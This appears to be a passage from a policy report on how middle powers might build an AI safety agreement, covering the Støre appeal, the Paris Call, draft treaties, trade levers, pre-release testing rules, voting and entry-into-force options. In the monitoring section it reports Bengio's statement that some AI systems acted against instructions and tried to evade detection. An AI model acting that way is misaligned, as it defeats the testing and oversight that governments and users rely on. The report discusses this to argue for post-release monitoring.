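Middle powers would remove little risk by promising not to build advanced AI, so an agreement among them would have to use what they control, such as access to their customers. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 do not go nearly that far.

### Calls, declarations and draft treaties

Jonas Gahr Støre, who announced the cluster munition talks as Norway's foreign minister in 2006, is now prime minister and has taken up the issue of AI. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that Norway would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Five days later, on 21 September, he and Finland's leaders published a joint appeal. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's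 *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Oslo Declaration of 2007 committed governments to a treaty by a fixed date, but Støre's AI appeal has neither a date nor a treaty. Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the appeal has no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

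On 9 November France gathered governments and companies to sign the Paris Call. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and a public collection of non-sensitive test results. Developers also promised to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

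Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

CeSIA helped organize the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed at its launch in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. With less than a month left, governments do not appear to have agreed on any.

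UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since proposed another deadline. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, before that deadline, so someone else will have to press states to meet it.

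The Canadian proposals mostly concern who should lead. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, AI policy advisers discussed an authority over AI companies that would be separate from the United States and China. One adviser doubted that Canada had the leverage, saying in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development. The same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

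In October a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to adopt a "Middle Power Charter" on defending their independence and cooperating on essential technologies. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) wants AI governance at the center of the charter.

Two draft treaties go much further. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wrote the first, which depends on American and Chinese leadership. Members would not develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or let anyone in their jurisdiction work toward it. They could impose sanctions on others who tried. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft also recognizes a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved if all else fails.

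The second draft is designed to start without either superpower. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in agreed steps, from tighter export controls to a full embargo, and all members would impose them together so that none faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defense.

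This second draft directly addresses the coalition's lack of leverage, but its later steps are hard to believe. Governments that could not get an exemption from a three-week American export ban in June are unlikely to embargo the United States, let alone threaten it with force.

The proposals that cite the landmine precedent are mainly about weapons. Kamnerdrat recommends that Thailand host a regional forum on military AI that includes campaigners, as the Ottawa Process did. In July the *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cited Canada's legacy in humanitarian treaty-making as a reason for Canada to lead, though within the CCW. The September appeal and the Paris Call do not mention landmines. The draft that would start without the superpowers relies on economic pressure, so it suits the plan to take its trade rules from the chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation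 treaties.

### Levers that the landmine campaign lacked

The landmine campaign could embarrass the United States but had nothing to withhold from it. Middle powers have more to bargain with on AI, although using any of it could hurt them.

| Lever | Who holds it | Likely retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market access | The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea | Tariffs, or an American ban on exporting models |
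| Public procurement | Every government | Trade complaints and pressure over defense cooperation |
| Chip-making equipment and materials | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea | Counter-controls on American parts and software |
| Data center sites | Countries with spare power, such as Norway and Canada | Companies build elsewhere |
| Joint testing | Countries with AI testing institutes, such as Britain and Canada | Companies stop sharing models early |

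**Market access** is the strongest of these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover, The Next Web reports. But the United States showed in June that it can withhold models too. A government that threatens to refuse a product has little bargaining power if its own companies can't do without it.

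**Procurement** needs no treaty, because governments can put conditions in their own contracts. Ariga proposes common requirements for audits, adversarial testing and incident reports, which suppliers would have to meet to win government business. Ariga would introduce these requirements through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains, so they would be hard to adopt over American objections. Allied armies also depend on American software updates, and Ariga compares them to European air forces with F-35 jets. Some of those air forces worry that the United States could ground the planes by withholding software.

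**Chip-making equipment** appears to be the strongest source of leverage because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding new machines would be slow to take effect and poorly targeted. Chips already in American data centers would keep working, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt first. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government a legal basis for controlling their sale.

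Data center sites give middle powers less leverage. Only about 18% of recently acquired computing capacity is outside the United States and China, and a company that dislikes one country's conditions can usually find another country willing to host it.

**Joint testing** is the easiest to start. Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security in October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Britain and Norway agreed in November to cooperate on AI security and international governance. Testing puts little pressure on a company unless regulators or buyers require a good result.

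### The rule

An agreement could ban certain uses of AI, limit how powerful a model anyone may train, or require developers to follow procedures such as testing.

A narrow ban is the easiest to agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that countries could start with agreements everyone would support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A 1972 treaty already bans developing those weapons by any means, so the new rule would add fairly little. A limit on training AI models would address the most serious fears about AI, but middle powers could apply it to almost none of the companies concerned.

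A proposed rule is too weak if every major developer endorses it without changing any plans, and too vague if negotiators can't say which existing models or uses it covers.

### A hypothetical coalition of 33 countries

This hypothetical example uses rough figures. Suppose the 27 EU members reach an agreement with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and South Korea. Together they produce about 30% of the world's economic output, a possible proxy for their share of AI customers. Their developers released 8 of the 88 notable AI models of 2025, or 9%. If they host two-thirds of the computing capacity outside the United States and China, they have about 12% of the world's total.

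The middle powers are choosing between two rules. The first would ban people and companies in their territory from using AI to help develop biological weapons. The second would require developers to let independent evaluators test any advanced model before selling it in these countries. The table covers the case in which Chinese developers ignore the second rule.

| Share covered | Ban on one use | Testing rule, if American developers comply | Testing rule, if American developers leave |
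| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable models | 9% | 66% | 9% |
| Computing capacity | 12% | At least 71% | 12% |
| Customers | 30% | 30% | 30%, but without the leading models |

Five American companies own 71% of computing capacity, counting their data centers in all countries. This figure somewhat overstates the rule's reach, since the companies also use that capacity for other things.

The testing rule will work only if American companies would rather comply than leave. A hypothetical company with $100 billion in annual sales and a 20% profit margin makes $6 billion of its annual profit in the 33 countries. Testing costs it $100 million a year. It also releases four new models a year, each a month late in those countries. If each model would have raised sales there by 10% during that month, the delays cost another $200 million in profit. The total of $300 million is 5% of the company's profit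 there, so it should stay.

The main economic reason for a coalition is that a country like Norway could not impose the same rule alone. Norway has about 0.4% of world output, so it would provide $80 million of the company's profit, less than the cost of the tests.

The US government could still change the calculation. A 5% tariff on $1 trillion of the members' annual exports would come to $50 billion a year, far more than the company's profit in their markets. Carmakers and farmers would then be paying for an AI rule and would complain to their governments. Washington could also forbid the company from submitting its models for testing.

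The testing rule has two other gaps. First, a company could build a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it, and several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. The members could partly close this gap by making permission to sell depend on how a developer secures all its advanced models, including unreleased ones. Second, people could download Chinese models whose developers never applied for approval, which would be harder to stop. If many customers switched to those models, the rule would penalize the companies that accepted testing.

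Even so, the testing rule is the better choice for this coalition because it could cover most leading developers, while a ban on one use would cover little beyond the members' own territory. However, the testing rule is more likely to provoke the United States.

### The evidence

AI companies hold most of the evidence of harm. A coalition could rely on their voluntary reports, require reports from companies that sell in its markets, or pay independent investigators. Whichever it chooses, it needs common terms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked the Security Council for a shared definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, each company could count only the failures it considered serious, much as cluster munition makers quoted a "hazardous dud rate" that counted only the duds they considered dangerous.

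The Paris signatories agreed to publish test results in a standard format. They also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but left open whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. If governments still learn of break-ins months later, and only from the company responsible, the evidence is not yet good enough to support a strict rule.

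### The host and the core group

Norway is the most obvious host, partly because of Støre's appeal. It also plans to make the safety of advanced AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation. Britain would add testing expertise, but its close ties to Washington could make it cautious, as they did in Dublin.

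Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September appeal and the Paris Call. The Netherlands would bring its chip-making equipment industry, and Canada its experience from the Ottawa Process. But the group has no member from Africa or Latin America, whose countries did much to keep the earlier treaties strict. Organizers could look to Kenya and South Africa, which signed the September appeal; Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call; and Barbados, which hosted the November summit.

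A host should also be ready to apply the rule at home. According to Just Security, Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 relies on private companies to comply voluntarily and names no authority to oversee them. This would make it awkward for Canada to ask other countries for mandatory tests.

Organizers must decide what role companies and campaigners will have. Developers signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which helped produce specific promises about shutdowns. Developers could also advise on a binding agreement, but if they start settling its wording, the core group has lost control. Disagreements among campaigners can also cause trouble. Kamnerdrat reports that leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons pressed allied scientists to drop arguments about arms races and global security, which alienated some of the scientists.

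### Voting

A two-thirds vote would again prevent one government from blocking the text. But an AI agreement needs the countries that have leverage, while the landmine treaty could do without any particular state. If small states outvoted the European Union on a testing rule and it stayed out, the agreement would be strict but backed by a much smaller market.

The voting rule could require two majorities, one of all participants and another of the states that would enforce the trade measures. This would give countries with large markets more power, which smaller countries may resent. A consensus rule would give every participant a veto, including any government that Washington had persuaded to object. If countries with large markets ask to attend only as observers, the text probably goes further than the organizers can enforce.

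### Entry into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of naming the states that must join. It can take effect only after 44 listed countries ratify it, all of which took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Some nuclear-armed states insisted on the list so that India, Israel and Pakistan could not stay outside the treaty. India objected to being listed and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

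The treaty's supporters won the vote, but the list stayed in the treaty. More than 175 countries have ratified it, but 30 years later it is not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still done some good, because its organization runs more than 300 monitoring stations that can detect nuclear explosions. But members can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

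There was good reason for the list, because a test ban would be of limited use without the countries likely to test. The same is true of an agreement to limit AI training, so it may make sense for one to require American and Chinese ratification and accept the risk of having to wait for it. But a rule that AI systems must be tested before they enter a market doesn't need either country as a member.

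| Entry-into-force rule | Could the 33 countries start alone? | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 20 states ratify | Yes | It could start without a large market |
| The United States and China must both ratify | No | Either can delay it forever |
| Members have 25% of the world's computing capacity | No | It almost certainly needs the United States |
| At least 20 states with 20% of world output ratify | Yes | The 33 would need the European Union |

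The third rule does not name any country, but the United States has 72% of the capacity. Without it, the members would need China and nearly everyone else. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a similar problem because it required ratification by industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions. After the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty needed Russia's ratification and did not take effect until 2005.

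The draft treaty that would take effect without the superpowers has both an economic and a population threshold. The 33 countries would easily meet the economic one but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need partners such as India, or a larger group that includes Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. Recruiting partners would slow the 33 countries down, but it would stop rich countries from writing the rules alone.

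The fourth option is the most practical for a testing rule. Before accepting any threshold, negotiators should calculate which countries could prevent the others from reaching it.

### Allies, monitoring and exit

Many likely members depend on the United States for defense, so they will want an exception for joint military operations. They could exempt all military AI, exempt only American systems in joint operations, or allow no exception. The second option resembles the cluster munition treaty's interoperability clause and would probably keep the most allies in the agreement. The United States also promotes the export of complete AI packages, from data centers to applications, as Ariga notes. A member could buy one for its army and then let civilian agencies use it. Ministries buying ordinary office software through defense contracts would be a sign that members were using the exception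 as a loophole.

For monitoring, members could accept developers' own test results, run separate national tests or create a joint testing body. Developers' results would cost little but be hard to trust, as the M85 showed. National tests would favor countries with experts and might produce conflicting verdicts. A joint body would give small members access to tests they couldn't run themselves. It could resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and equipment. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends considering this model.

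Bengio told the Security Council that some AI systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, so a model that passes a test could still behave badly afterwards. Monitoring would therefore have to continue after release, and the rule would need to let members suspend sales. If developers submit models only to the most lenient evaluator, or if no model ever fails, the tests are probably too weak.

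A testing rule should be easier to keep than the landmine ban, because a country near Russia benefits from checking the AI it buys whether or not Russia does the same. Economic pressure is a more likely reason for a member to leave, since the United States could offer it lower tariffs in return for dropping the tests. Members could prepare by agreeing to share the cost of retaliation, require a year's notice of withdrawal, and review the technical standards every two years so that a government with a reasonable complaint need not leave. If members granted separate waivers to favored suppliers, that would be an early sign that the agreement was breaking up.

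### Direct agreement between the United States and China

The strongest alternative is an agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They have about 82% of recently acquired computing capacity and released about 91% of the notable models of 2025. A limit that both enforced would cover far more than the 33 countries could, without relying on stigma or trade threats. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that neither country wants a disaster, so they could cooperate even where formal regulation is not possible.

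After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and China's account was that AI should remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

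The talks have produced no public text that anyone could verify. Either leader could abandon an oral understanding, and neither country has let the other inspect its AI developers. An agreement might also serve the two powers better than everyone else. For example, they could agree to keep their best models away from terrorists but define the restriction so broadly that allies and poorer countries also lost access.

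Middle powers have no good substitute for this route if they want a limit on training. Their own agreement could still support it by developing tests and incident definitions, which the United States and China might accept more readily from a third party than from each other. The agreement could also get in the way if Washington saw a testing rule as a burden on American companies that did not apply to their Chinese rivals. Applying the same tests to Chinese models would weaken that complaint, but members would have to enforce the rule against downloads as well as sales.

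Waiting for Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement would avoid that conflict, but the members would learn nothing in the meantime about the models they were buying. They can begin joint testing and adopt common procurement rules now, and both would remain useful with or without that agreement.
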